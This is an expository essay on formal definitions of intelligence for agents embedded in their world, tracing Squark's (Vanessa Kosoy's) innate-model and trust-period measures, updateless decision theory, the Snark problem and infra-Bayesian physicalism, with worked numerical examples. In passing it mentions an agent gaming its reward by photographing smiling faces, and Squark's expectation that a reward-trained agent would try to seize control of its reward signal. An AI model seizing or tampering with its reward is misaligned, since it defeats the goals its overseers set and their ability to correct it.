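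Orseau and Ring's measure can express this case if someone supplies ρ. A program that immediately takes one prize is worth 1. A program that tries to crack the box is worth 10 times the probability that its hardware stays cool enough, so it is better if that probability is above 10%. The probability depends on the chip, the cooling and the efficiency of the code. A tester who knows nothing about the machine has no basis for choosing between the two programs.

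The utility function raises a similar problem. Orseau and Ring's u can rate the world itself instead of the agent's observations. This matters because an agent rewarded for seeing smiling faces might put a photograph of them in front of its camera. But if the goal is to make diamonds, u has to pick out carbon atoms, each bonded to four others, in whatever description of the world ρ uses. Soares calls this ontology identification and regards it as unsolved.

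Embedding also causes problems for the agent's own reasoning. Suppose an agent considers only worlds that take at most a thousand computation steps per turn. Simulating them all takes the agent more than a thousand steps, so any world that contains the agent also takes more than a thousand, and the agent assigns its own existence a probability of zero. The problem remains even with unlimited computation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's hypotheses leave out every world that contains another AIXI, because such a world is not computable even in the weak sense that AIXI requires. Demski and Garrabrant survey more such obstacles in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

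Orseau and Ring's scores remain defined despite these obstacles, because their measure compares initial programs by what happens when the world runs them. It doesn't specify how an agent should reason about itself, and the best program may or may not contain a model of itself. This is an advantage for a definition, but it doesn't help a designer find the best program.

### Where the machine model went

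In these measures, the machine model is part of ρ. The machine's instruction set is part of the world's laws, its speed and memory are properties of a particular object in the world, and the rule for late actions is whatever the world does when the agent hasn't acted yet. If a tester leaves any of these out of ρ, the score is still undefined, and if the tester gets any of them wrong, the programs may be ranked incorrectly.

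Unlike a fixed *M*, ρ can describe a machine that is uncertain, breakable or open to improvement. But the machine's description is no longer in one place where another researcher could check it. Orseau and Ring concede that, for narrow AI, their framework may be a step backward from Russell and Subramanian's, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations and makes that exchange harder to reason about. A designer still has to examine the hardware separately. Hibbard holds that the designers of an embedded agent must verify that the resources running its program will compute it accurately, and suggests that the program could include logic for checking additional resources.

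Attempts to specify ρ also depend on a reference machine. Leuenberger takes the sequence of an agent's mental states to be the output of a universal computer running a random program, and keeps only the sequences that contain the agent's present state. Although that state is supposed to hold all relevant knowledge, including any knowledge of the hardware, the initial probabilities still depend on the choice of universal computer.

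In a recent successor, *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) define an agent as a finite automaton inside a universal environment such as the Game of Life. The environment both runs the agent and serves as the reference machine for measuring the complexity of its behaviour. Their measure, interactivity, is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus the complexity of that behaviour given the past. If the next stretch of behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 200 bits given the agent's history, the agent's interactivity is 800 bits. An agent that repeats itself scores low because its behaviour is simple, and one that acts at random scores low because its past doesn't help predict its future.

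Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity. They need no explicit cap on memory because any finite agent is smaller than its world. However, their measure rewards continual adaptation rather than success at a goal. They only speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn goal-directed behaviour of equal or lower interactivity. The measure also depends on the choice of reference machine, and only the invariance theorem limits that dependence.

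*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* proposes to constrain ρ by specifying part of it explicitly. A tester would write down a tentative model of how the world behaves, which might cover only the agent's computer, and use a Solomonoff distribution for the rest.

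## A measure with the machine model written in

Programmers already have a tentative model of the machine they write for, because nobody can write code without some idea of what the machine's instructions do. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, by the LessWrong contributor Squark, built a measure of intelligence on this observation in 2013. The February 2014 revision, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, calls the assumed description of the machine the innate model, N.

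The measure can't give N zero confidence, because the programmer would then have nothing to work from. Squark also rules out full confidence, arguing that an agent certain of N would have no need to learn. That is true only if N describes everything, since an agent certain of an N that covers just the computer would still have the rest of the world to learn about. A better reason to rule out full confidence is that computers break and people describe them wrongly.

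### What the innate model contains

The measure represents a world as a sequence of natural numbers, one for each moment, each encoding a complete state. In the simplest case, N describes a universal Turing machine with a few sensor registers. The machine has to follow its rules, but the sensor registers may change in any way. Suppose a counter holds 3 and the next instruction adds 1. A history in which the counter becomes 4 while a sensor jumps from 0 to 9 is compatible with N, but one in which the counter becomes 7 is not.

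N can also include a model of the machine's surroundings, or it can describe a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, with the agent as a particular group of cells. In the 2013 version, Squark distinguished three kinds of model:

- A constraint model sorts changes of state into allowed and forbidden ones, without giving probabilities.
- A complete model gives the probability of every next state after every history.
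- A dynamics model gives probabilities for changes of state but leaves the initial conditions open.

A separate rule identifies the agent's code from the state of the world, for example by looking up which program is in the machine's memory at time 0. The utility function rates histories between 0 and 1 and is also defined in N's terms, so it can count live cells or anything else that N represents. If N cannot represent a broken machine, the agent's preferences may behave unpredictably once it discovers that it can be destroyed. Squark therefore advises that N allow for the machine's destruction.

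N can include the programmer. A program's score is then the value of the programmer's decision to load it, which is how Squark thinks people should understand the measure in general. But a simpler N is easier to analyse, and it keeps the agent's intelligence separate from the details of its programmer.

One commenter asked what happens if N describes classical particles but the world is quantum-mechanical. A quantum state has a different format from a list of particle positions, so the true theory would seem to violate N immediately. Squark replied that a hypothesis only has to produce the history of the quantities that appear in N. The true hypothesis would combine quantum mechanics with an explanation of how classical behaviour arises from it, and would agree with N for a long time. It would be longer because it has to include both parts, so describing the machine in terms that fit physics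 badly makes the truth look more complex.

### The trust period

The measure considers every program H that could compute the world's history, and gives it the weight

w(H) = 2^(−L(H)) × (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)).

- L(H) is the length of H in bits, so 2^(−L(H)) is the usual Solomonoff weight.
- t(H) is the number of steps for which H remains compatible with N. It is infinite if H never violates N.
- t is the trust period, the timescale over which the tester expects N to hold. It is the same for every hypothesis.
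- e is the mathematical constant 2.718...

Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities.

The factor in brackets is 0 for a hypothesis that violates N from the start and 1 for one that never violates it. A hypothesis keeps about 10% of its Solomonoff weight if it obeys N for a tenth of the trust period, 63% if it obeys N for exactly one trust period, and 95% if it obeys N for three.

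The trust period t determines where the measure falls between two earlier frameworks. If t is very small, almost every hypothesis keeps its full weight, and the result is close to Orseau and Ring's measure with a Solomonoff prior as ρ. If t is extremely large, only worlds that obey N forever have much weight, and N works like Russell and Subramanian's fixed machine *M*.

### Two hypotheses and two programs

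A simplified example shows how strongly t can affect a ranking. The formula uses infinitely many hypotheses in practice, but suppose there are only two. In the freezing world, everything stops after 10 steps, which violates N. This world takes only 10 bits to describe because nothing happens after it stops. In the lasting world, the machine works forever as N describes, and the description takes 30 bits.

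A quick program collects a modest prize within the first 10 steps and then stops, so its utility is 0.5 in both worlds. A patient program prepares for 100 steps and then collects everything, so its utility is 0 in the freezing world and 1 in the lasting world.

With a trust period of 1,000 steps, the factor for the freezing world is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 0.00995, so that world's weight is 0.00995/1,024, or about 9.7 × 10^(−6). The lasting world's weight is 2^(−30), or about 9.3 × 10^(−10), which is about 10,000 times smaller, so the patient program scores almost nothing.

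| Trust period | Freezing world : lasting world | Quick program | Patient program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 10,000 : 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10.5 million steps | 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 billion steps | 1 : 95 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

The programs, the hypotheses and N are the same in every row, but the ranking depends on how long the tester trusts N. The quick program ranks first at 1,000 steps, and the patient program ranks first at a billion.

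The crossover point follows from the formula. When t is much larger than t(H), the factor 1 − e^(−t(H)/t) is approximately t(H)/t. The two weights are therefore equal when 2^(−10) × 10/t = 2^(−30), which gives t = 10 × 2^20, or about 10.5 million. In general, a hypothesis that always obeys N catches up with a shorter one that violates it when

t ≈ t(H) × 2^(number of extra bits),

where t(H) belongs to the hypothesis that violates N. Each extra bit in the longer hypothesis doubles the trust period it needs.

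### Why the 2013 version needed less trust

The 2013 version used a sharp cut-off, which would have eliminated the freezing world at any t above 10. Squark called its weighting the quasi-Solomonoff distribution. For a given constraint model, it is the Solomonoff prior restricted to histories that obey the model during the first t steps, the "learning time". Squark compared this to updating the prior after observing the world behave as the model describes for a period.

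The other kinds of model need different constructions. A complete model gives the probabilities during the learning time, and the Solomonoff distribution gives them afterwards. The construction for a dynamics model uses two imagined universes. The first is drawn from the Solomonoff distribution, and the second starts from the same initial conditions and follows the model. The construction keeps only the cases in which the two universes match during the learning time.

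The 2013 version reads the agent's program from the world at the end of the learning time, so t stands for evidence about the machine from before the agent starts. In the 2014 version, Squark's example reads the program at time 0, and t covers the period when the agent is working.

Squark changed the cut-off so that confidence in N could vary continuously. The new factor equals the probability that H outlasts a random, exponentially distributed deadline with an average of t steps. The 2014 weighting therefore blends many sharp cut-offs, including some very early ones. With t = 11, the sharp rule removes the freezing world, but under the smooth rule that world still outweighs the lasting world by more than 600,000 to 1. Even when the average deadline is a million steps, about one deadline in 100,000 falls within the first 10 steps. The freezing world's 20-bit advantage is worth a factor of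 about a million, so it still outweighs the lasting world by about 10 to 1.

A commenter on the 2014 post argued that a very short hypothesis could dominate the true one indefinitely if it agreed with N for a single step. The example was a world whose states are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, lined up so that the first state matches N. Squark replied that the agent can eliminate false hypotheses as it gathers data, and that it can function only if t is large enough to suppress even the simplest hypotheses that soon violate N.

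The reply is correct, but the doubling rule shows how large t might have to be. A machine running a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^26 steps. A trust period of that length makes up for only about 88 extra bits against a hypothesis that lasts one step, and 88 bits is the size of 11 characters of ordinary text. A realistic description of a computer and its surroundings could easily be more than 88 bits longer than the counting hypothesis. In such cases, t can't be an engineer's estimate of how long the hardware will last.

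The damage to a ranking also depends on how well programs could do under the false hypothesis. If all programs do equally well under it, the hypothesis adds the same amount to every score, and the gaps between programs shrink but their order doesn't change. The freezing world reverses the order in the example because the quick program does better in it.

### What would happen if the machine contained this program

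With these weights, a tester could average utility over all the worlds in which the machine contains a given program. Squark rejects this ordinary conditioning because it gives a program credit for the kind of world it tends to appear in.

For example, suppose a rich world and a poor world are equally likely. Utility is 0.9 in the rich world and 0.1 in the poor one, whatever the machine runs. Programmers write program A 90% of the time in the rich world and 10% of the time in the poor one. Otherwise they write program B. The average utility of worlds containing A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while for B it is 0.18, even though neither program affects utility.

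This kind of score follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates a choice by the outcome one would expect after learning that someone had made it. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* also considers a score based on causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice by what it causes. The tester imagines a "divine intervention" that puts the program into the machine regardless of what happened before. Programs A and B then both score 0.5, as they should.

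The intervention gives worse results when something in the world predicts the program. Squark's example is a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. Before the agent starts, a predictor prepares two boxes. It always puts 0.1 of utility in the second box, and puts 0.8 in the first only if it predicts that the program will take that box alone. A program that takes only the first box gets 0.8, and one that takes both gets 0.1. But if an intervention inserts the program after the predictor has filled the boxes, their contents no longer depend on the program. Taking both then always gives 0.1 more, so the causal score favours the program that would actually get less.

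Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids both mistakes. It treats a choice as the output of a process and considers what would follow if the process produced that output, including any effects on anyone who predicts that output. In Squark's measure, the process is whatever in the world puts a program into the machine. If that process had produced the one-box program, the predictor would have foreseen this and filled the first box.

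Squark's first attempt to formalise this idea, in 2013, used two predictors of utility with the same limit on running time. Both are given the laws of the world and its random events, but only one is also given the program the machine contains. With a great deal of time, the other predictor can work out the program, so the extra information adds nothing. With very little time, neither can use its information. Squark chose the limit in between at which the extra information raises the estimated utility most, but doubted that this gain could sensibly be compared across programs. The 2013 post therefore defines what makes a program maximally intelligent but gives no scale for comparing other programs, and it leaves open whether a maximally intelligent program exists.

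The 2014 version does provide a scale. It calculates the score of a program Q₀ as follows:

1. Take a hypothesis H. Since H computes the whole history, it determines which program the machine contains, usually one other than Q₀.
2. Suppose that the machine in this history contained Q₀ anyway.
3. Estimate the utility under that supposition, using enough logical reasoning to find its consequences but not enough to refute it.
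4. Repeat this for every hypothesis and average the estimates according to the weights w(H).

Step 3 requires probabilities for statements that logic has already settled. Squark uses a method that a contributor called Benja proposed earlier. It uses a fair coin toss for every statement in a formal system to decide whether to call it true, then discards every assignment that contains a contradiction of at most a certain length, called the depth of analysis. The probability of a statement is the share of the remaining assignments in which it is true.

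For example, let *a* be "the machine contains Q₀" and *b* be "the utility is at least one half". Before any analysis, the four possible assignments of truth values to *a* and *b* are equally likely. A short proof that *a* implies *b* eliminates the assignment in which *a* is true and *b* is false. In the only remaining assignment where *a* is true, *b* is also true, so the probability of *b* given *a* is 1. A longer proof might show that *a* is false, which would eliminate that assignment too and leave no way to estimate the utility if *a* were true. The measure therefore uses the greatest depth at which *a* is still possible.

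One commenter asked whether stopping just before this refutation might cause new problems. Squark answered that stopping there gives the right values in simple cases, where a short proof links each choice to its utility and only a long proof shows which choice the algorithm makes. This order isn't guaranteed in general, and if the refutation of *a* is shorter than the proof of its consequences, the analysis stops before deriving anything useful. The score therefore depends on which proofs are short in the chosen formal system, as well as on N and t.

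Squark found no simple description of the best program under this measure, because the agent's computations take time and have side effects in the world. AIXI, the best agent under Legg and Hutter's measure, does have a simple description.

### The conjectured critical value

Someone still has to choose the trust period, t. Squark observed that an agent that can't trust its own mind can't deduce anything, while one with a long trust period can use what it already knows to learn more. Squark therefore conjectured that there is a critical value, t*, at which this learning becomes possible, and expected the intelligence score to be non-smooth there, like a physical quantity at a phase transition. Squark suggested using t* as the trust period, since an updateless measure should rely on as little prior updating as possible. The post offers no proof and no way to calculate t*.

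For a fixed program, the score has no kink or jump at any finite value of t. Let z = e^(−1/t), which lies between 0 and 1. The weight of H is then 2^(−L(H)) × (1 − z^(t(H))), and the utility estimated under H doesn't depend on t. The score is therefore one power series in z divided by another, and the coefficients of each series have a finite total. Both series are smooth for every z below 1, and the denominator is never zero, so the score is smooth too.

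A weaker form of the conjecture could still be true. A program's score may rise steeply over a narrow range of t, and the highest score available to any program can have a kink where one program overtakes another. In the example with two worlds, the higher of the two scores stays at 0.5 until t reaches about 10.5 million, then begins to rise because the patient program now scores higher. But this kink shows only that the ranking has changed, so we can't use it to judge whether an agent can accumulate knowledge.

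### Leaving the goal open

The measure described so far requires a particular utility function, and some utility functions make very simple programs optimal. If the goal is for an output register to stay at 0, a program that does nothing may get the highest score. Squark therefore proposed a variant that separates intelligence from the choice of goal.

In this variant, N connects the machine to a storage device but doesn't specify what the device contains. Whatever formula the device holds at time 0 becomes the utility function. A program has to do well across many possible goals, so it benefits from reading the formula and acting on it. A program that does nothing succeeds only in worlds where inactivity scores well under the formula. Legg and Hutter's environments also set many tasks, but they do so through a reward signal, and Squark expected a real agent trained on rewards to try to seize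 control of the signal.

This variant still favours some goals over others. Each hypothesis must also describe the contents of the storage device, so goals with short formulas get more weight, and the reference machine determines which formulas are short.

### Whether the reference machine stops mattering

In a comment on the 2013 post, Squark claimed that the influence of the reference machine "asymptotically vanishes" in the tail of the Solomonoff distribution, where the long hypotheses are. The quasi-Solomonoff distribution draws on this tail by design, and draws on it more when the model of the machine is more complex. Squark therefore recommended using the most detailed model possible and a very simple reference machine, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal formal language for defining functions).

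This claim is partly right. Hypotheses that obey a detailed N share the information in it, so their relative weights stay the same if a reference machine needs more bits to encode that information.

Changing the reference machine can still reverse a ranking if it lengthens some hypotheses more than others, as happened with the lever game and the maze. Suppose a new reference machine needs 40 bits for the lasting world instead of 30, and still needs 10 for the freezing world. With a trust period of a billion steps, the odds were 95 to 1 in favour of the lasting world and are now about 11 to 1 against it. The patient program's score drops from 0.99 to 0.09, and the quick program wins again. The crossover point moves from 10.5 million steps to about 10.7 billion.

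Trusting N for longer, with a large enough t, removes the disagreement between two given reference machines about worlds that eventually violate N. It does not change the relative weights of worlds that never violate N, because the factor in the formula is 1 for all of them. Suppose two worlds both contain a perfectly working machine, and their descriptions take 30 and 35 bits. The odds are then 32 to 1 in favour of the first world. If another reference machine swaps these lengths, the odds become 32 to 1 in favour of the second, at every value of t.

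The lengths of the hypotheses don't help either. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that changing the reference machine can increase any hypothesis's share of the total weight by a factor of up to 4^c, whatever its length, where c is the constant from the invariance theorem. The change in the hypothesis's own length contributes a factor of up to 2^c, and the change in the total contributes another.

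Squark's claim is more plausible for prediction, but it matters whether the reference machines are chosen before or after the data. Predictions based on two machines chosen beforehand usually converge as more data are collected. But the philosophical study *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that, for data already collected, one can find two Solomonoff priors whose probabilities for those data differ by any ratio. A tester who has settled on N and a finite t is in a similar position, because someone else can still choose a reference machine that gives a different result.

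For agents that act, even unlimited data may not be enough. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, because AIXI expects zero reward forever if it deviates. It then does worse than random guessing, which gets half the bits right.

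A world that punishes deviation in this way can be compatible with an N that describes only the computer, because the program runs as it should and the punishment comes from outside. The trust period therefore never reduces the weight of such a world. A more detailed N could exclude it, but only if the tester knows enough about the surroundings to describe them. Müller's failure to find a natural computer also leaves the lambda calculus as one reasonable convention among several.

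## What the explicit machine model costs, and the attempts to reduce the cost

On 8 March 2014, about two weeks after publishing the measure built on an innate model N and a trust period t, Squark listed four defects in it and proposed a second version to replace it. All four defects come from requiring the real world to obey N for about t steps.

### Four defects of the February version

The theory doesn't fix the value of t, although that value can determine which program ranks first. An engineer's estimate of the processor's lifetime may be far too short, and the agent can't learn the right value from experience, because t is part of the formula that sets the starting weights of hypotheses.

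The use of N and t also conflicts with updateless decision theory (UDT), on which Squark had based the measure. Counterfactual mugging, a standard puzzle, shows what "updateless" means. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent to give up 0.1 utility. On heads, it adds 0.8, but only if it predicts that the agent would have accepted on tails. An agent that sees tails and updates on it has nothing left to gain, so it refuses. Before the toss, though, a policy of accepting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. UDT recommends accepting because it evaluates every choice from the standpoint of the original prior. Favouring worlds that agree with N amounts to updating that prior on the claim that the machine works, and *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* had already conceded that the framework was "partially updated".

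This partial update gives wrong answers when the agent might not exist. Suppose that on heads nobody builds the agent's machine, and the predictor rewards the agent's policy by doing something else the agent values. The heads world then violates N from the start, so it gets zero weight. Only the tails world remains, and a policy of paying looks like a pure loss of 0.1. Squark noticed the same problem in acausal trade, where agents in separate worlds each do what the other values because each can predict the other. An N that allows for the machine's absence might avoid the problem, as might a quantum-mechanical N whose utility function covers branches of the universe without the agent. A simple N, such as a Turing machine with sensors, does neither.

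The most serious defect appears when N is slightly wrong. Suppose the agent discovers that its machine first broke one of N's rules at step 5. This refutes every hypothesis in which the machine obeys N for longer. The surviving hypotheses all agree with N for the same length of time, so the factor that depends on t is equal for all of them and cancels out. Suppose one survivor takes 30 bits to describe, and in it the machine produces garbage from now on. Another takes 50 bits, and in it the machine works normally apart from that one slip. The odds in favour of garbage are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one, however long the trust period is. Squark compared an agent in this position to a Boltzmann brain, which forms by chance from random particles, with false memories, and has no grounds for trusting its own thoughts.

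Squark's example is an agent whose N describes a human brain at the level of particle physics. The agent then finds out that it is a computer simulation that tracks only molecules. Its neurons fire as before and it reasons just as well, but the simulation doesn't follow the laws of particle physics in detail, so N fails almost at once. If N fails after one step and the trust period is a billion steps, the true hypothesis starts with a handicap of a factor of a billion, or about 30 extra bits. Once the evidence overcomes this handicap, the agent no longer has any special reason to expect its brain to go on working.

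A description of the brain in terms of neurons would also have been true of the simulation. A sparse model is less likely to be false, but it gives the programmer less information about the machine and lets the choice of reference machine influence the score more. To limit that influence, Squark had recommended in 2013 that N be as detailed as possible. But each added detail could be wrong. If a model contains 100 independent details and each is 99% likely to be right, the whole model has a 37% chance of being right. With 1,000 such details, the chance is 0.004%.

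### An ideal machine and a physical world

The March version escapes this dilemma by no longer requiring the real world to obey N. It uses two worlds. In the ideal world, the agent's machine follows N forever and nothing can damage it. The physical world can be any computable world, and it may contain working machines, broken ones, rough copies or none at all. The intelligence of a program *q* is:

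I(*q*) = E_T[E_D[E_L[U(Y) | Q(X) = *q*]] | N]

- T is a program that computes X, the history of the ideal world. Its probability comes from the Solomonoff prior, restricted to programs that never violate N.
- D is a program that computes Y, the history of the physical world. Its probability comes from the full Solomonoff prior, with no restriction.
- Q(X) is the agent program that the machine in the ideal world contains.
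- U rates the physical world between 0 and 1.
- E_T and E_D are averages over T and D, and E_L is an estimate based on logical reasoning.

Only logic connects the two worlds, and no signal passes between them. If two calculators in different cities work out the same sum, we can infer the answer on one from the answer on the other, unless one is faulty. Similarly, the process that programs a real machine may follow roughly the same computation as T. If so, supposing that the ideal machine contains *q* implies that the real machine also contains *q*, perhaps with errors. A program scores well if its imperfect copies do well in the physical world.

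Squark also changed the logical estimate. The February version reasoned as far as it could without refuting the supposition that the machine contains the program. The March version draws random strings of bits and keeps those that encode a proof about a binary digit of the utility. Each proof shows whether the digit is 0 or 1 if the ideal machine contains *q*. Proofs of both values can exist, because a false supposition implies anything, but shorter proofs are more likely to be drawn. If the shortest proof for 1 takes 20 bits and the shortest proof for 0 takes 30, and we ignore all longer proofs, the digit is 1 with a probability of about 99.9%.

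This formula drops the trust period. In the mugging example, the world in which nobody builds the machine keeps its full weight, so a policy of paying is worth 0.35 again if short proofs link the policy to the predictor's reward. A simulated brain can learn what it is made of without contradicting N, because N describes only the ideal world.

An inaccurate N can still do harm, though more gradually. If N describes a machine quite unlike the real one, there may be no short proof connecting the two, and the score then has little to do with how the real machine would perform. Self-trust also remains a problem in mathematics, because a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that reasons within such a system therefore can't fully justify relying on it. Squark thought solving this would take a more sophisticated theory of logical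 uncertainty.

### Goals for every possible world

The drawback of the March version is that the tester must define the goal for every possible world. In the February version, a utility function could refer to whatever N described. Now the physical world can be any sequence of natural numbers, and U must assign a value to every such sequence.

Squark outlined a method for an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life. The tester fixes a rule that translates any sequence into a history of live and dead cells. In most worlds, some cells will obey the rules of Life and others won't. The utility function rates the cells that obey as usual, rates the others by a different rule, and adds the two values. Squark suggested several rules for the cells that don't obey, including a value of zero and a constant value per cell.

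The choice between these rules can change which program ranks higher. Suppose each glider is worth 0.1. The first program produces three gliders and no lawless cells, and the second produces two gliders and ten lawless cells. If lawless cells are worth nothing, the first program leads by 0.3 to 0.2. If each is worth 0.02, the second leads by 0.4 to 0.3. Squark argued that the choice of translation rule matters little, because a short extra program can convert one encoding into another. That argument relies on the same kind of constant as the invariance theorem, and the resulting bound is too loose to guarantee that a ranking stays the same.

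### The Snarks

In a follow-up post, Squark described another defect that also affects the March version. A reference machine that favours one strange world can determine which program is best, as in Legg and Hutter's measure.

Squark's example is a world inhabited by Snarks. When a Snark sees a robot whose code is "000000...", it produces a huge amount of utility. When it sees a robot with any other code, it eats the robot and produces a huge amount of negative utility. If the Snark world has 99% of the weight, and utility there is set to 1 for the code of zeros and 0 for any other, then the code of zeros scores at least 0.99 and no other program scores more than 0.01. A string of zeros is therefore the most intelligent program by this measure.

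Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior traps AIXI by punishing it for its actions. Snarks instead punish a program for its text, as Orseau and Ring's environments can. A program can't protect itself by first learning about Snarks, because a program that can learn is not a string of zeros, so the Snarks will eat it.

The March version uses the Solomonoff prior twice, once over physical worlds and once over ideal worlds, and Squark considered only the second use a real problem. The prior over physical worlds could count as part of the agent's goal, and the agent could read that prior's reference machine from the same storage device as its utility function. But someone still has to decide what the device contains, or how to weight its possible contents. The prior over ideal worlds needed a different remedy because it determines where in the physical world the agent appears.

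### A child machine and an adult machine

Squark's remedy is to divide the hardware into two machines. The adult machine acts on the world. The child machine receives the same observations and can read at least the adult's outputs, but it has no outputs of its own and can only write to a "template memory". When the human operator chooses, the contents of this memory become the adult machine's program.

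The measure now scores programs for the child machine by what they write. The score is calculated as if the template memory ended up with the contents the child program would have produced from the observations it received, without assuming that the child machine contains that program. A Snark that reads the child's code therefore doesn't affect the score, although a Snark that reads the adult's code still does.

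To calculate the effect, suppose there are two worlds, the Snark world and an ordinary one. In the ordinary world, a useful adult program earns 1 and a string of zeros earns 0. One child program always writes zeros, another always writes the useful program, and a third looks for Snarks and then writes whichever of the two suits the world.

| Child program | Snark world | Ordinary world | Score if Snarks have 99% of the weight | Score if Snarks have 1% |
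|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes zeros | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Always writes the useful program | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Looks first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The program that looks first is best under both priors, as Squark wanted. But the other two still swap ranks when the prior changes, and with 99% of the weight on Snarks, the program that looks first beats the one that always writes zeros by only 0.01. The remedy also depends on what the child can observe. If the Snarks stay hidden until the adult program starts, the child learns nothing by looking first. Squark suggested running a demonstration program on the adult machine during childhood to give the child more to learn from, but a Snark that saw this program would eat the robot.

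Dividing the hardware brings back an assumption that the series of posts set out to remove. The child program is scored on the assumption that the child machine follows the rules, so it can't take account of damage to that machine or side effects of its own computation. Only the program it writes for the adult machine counts as part of the physical world.

Squark hoped for a theorem showing that the new score depends only weakly on the reference machine, but did not state or prove one. Limited logical reasoning raised another problem, because a prior over proofs can be biased just as a prior over worlds can. To deal with this, Squark proposed a third stage, a "fetus" that learns mathematics before it receives any observations, but left the details for later.

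### The thermostat question

One reader asked to see the calculation for a real device with a complete specification, such as a thermostat or a circuit that adds 32-bit numbers. Squark answered that doing this literally would be very complicated. The Solomonoff probabilities are uncomputable. The logical probabilities involve counting weighted proofs, and Squark wasn't sure anyone had found the correct definition of them. A demonstration might be possible with a simpler, computable set of worlds.

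Such a demonstration is easy to invent for a thermostat. Suppose there are three possible worlds: a cold house with correct wiring (probability 1/2), a warm house with correct wiring (1/4), and a cold house with the heater's wiring reversed (1/4). Utility is 1 if the house is comfortable and 0 if it isn't. A program that turns the heater on when the house is cold succeeds in the first two worlds and scores 0.75. The opposite program succeeds only in the third and scores 0.25.

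The calculation is simple because it omits everything that distinguishes Squark's measure. We chose the three worlds and their probabilities by hand, and we could see what each program would do without searching for proofs. With a different electrician, the second program might win. Under Squark's definition, a general rule would determine the worlds and weights, but nobody can carry out the required calculation.

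### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Squark was an earlier LessWrong account of Vanessa Kosoy, who has since confirmed this on the forum. Kosoy and Appel (2021) returned to the problem in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, using different mathematics to define a program score that contains neither N nor t.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a theory for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. An embedded agent can never assume this, because it is smaller than the world and can't hold a complete description of it. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Suppose the agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If a bet on tails loses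 1 on heads and 0 on tails, its worst-case expected loss is 0.7. If declining the bet means a certain loss of 0.5, the agent declines.

A hypothesis in this framework is a joint belief about physics and about the outputs of programs. From it, a mathematical operation called the bridge transform computes which programs the physical world is running. The world counts as running a program to the extent that the world would be different if the program's output were different. Suppose a lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if a program's output were 1, and 0.2 if it were 0. The difference is 0.7, and Kosoy and Appel prove that there is then at most a 0.3 probability that nothing is running the program. A rock doesn't run a program that tests for prime numbers, because the rock would be the same whatever the program's outputs were.

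This test still depends partly on what the observer knows. If a hypothesis already includes the output of a program, the bridge transform treats the world as running that program. Kosoy and Appel leave open whether there is an objective fact about which programs the world runs.

The bridge transform also locates the agent by finding the inputs on which the world runs the agent's code. AIXI's hypotheses need "bridge rules" that specify, for example, which physical events correspond to which pixels of its camera, and these rules make the hypotheses longer. Physicalist hypotheses don't need them. It also causes no problem if a brain turns out to be a molecular simulation, since the simulation runs the same program as the brain would.

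The score of a program G compares its policy with random policies:

g(G) = −log Pr[a random policy does at least as well as G's own]

The tester chooses the baseline distribution that the random policy comes from, and evaluates the policy as if G's code had produced it. With logarithms to base 2, a program scores 10 bits if one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, and 3 bits if one in eight does. If a quarter of the policies from another baseline did at least as well as the 10-bit program, that program would score only 2 bits.

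This comparison also appears to stop the Snarks from affecting the score. A Snark that reacts only to the text of G's code causes the same loss whatever policy we imagine the code producing, so it adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. Worlds that punish particular actions can still change the score, so a dogmatic prior remains a problem.

Kosoy and Appel's approach still needs a reference machine, because they suggest simplicity priors for both the hypotheses and the baseline, and a simplicity prior requires a language in which to measure description length. They had not yet defined a natural counterpart of the Solomonoff prior for their hypotheses, or proved that scores can rise without limit.

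### What takes the place of N

Kosoy and Appel's definition still contains assumptions about the agent's machine. A program's policy is defined mathematically as whatever its code returns, so the string 0110 has no policy until someone specifies the programming language. The beliefs about physics include the machine's speed and memory, much as Orseau and Ring's distribution ρ does. If a chip is too slow to finish the calculation, the world never runs that part of the program, so the answer has no effect.

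Kosoy and Appel also assume that the agent has access to a computer and that a fixed rule connects the computer's reports with mathematical facts. If the agent asks the computer to run a program and sees the answer 1, the rule excludes every case in which the program's true output is not 1. This assumes much less than a full description of the hardware, but it also lets the agent determine when it can rely on its machine.

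Kosoy and Appel treat false memories similarly. Suppose someone gives a robot a false memory of having pressed a red button, but no machine ever ran the robot's program to make that decision. Then what the program would do next doesn't count for or against the robot's policy. They exclude such cases because an agent can't learn unless it can trust its memory. They also exclude cases in which the computer malfunctions.

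This exclusion replaces the trust period, which the February version used to give less weight to worlds in which the machine soon fails. Those worlds now keep their weight, but a program is judged only on the decisions it makes while its memories are real and its computer works. A robot that sees an anvil about to fall and moves aside still gets credit, because it decided before any damage occurred. Kosoy and Appel call the rule tentative because they had only one result in its favour.

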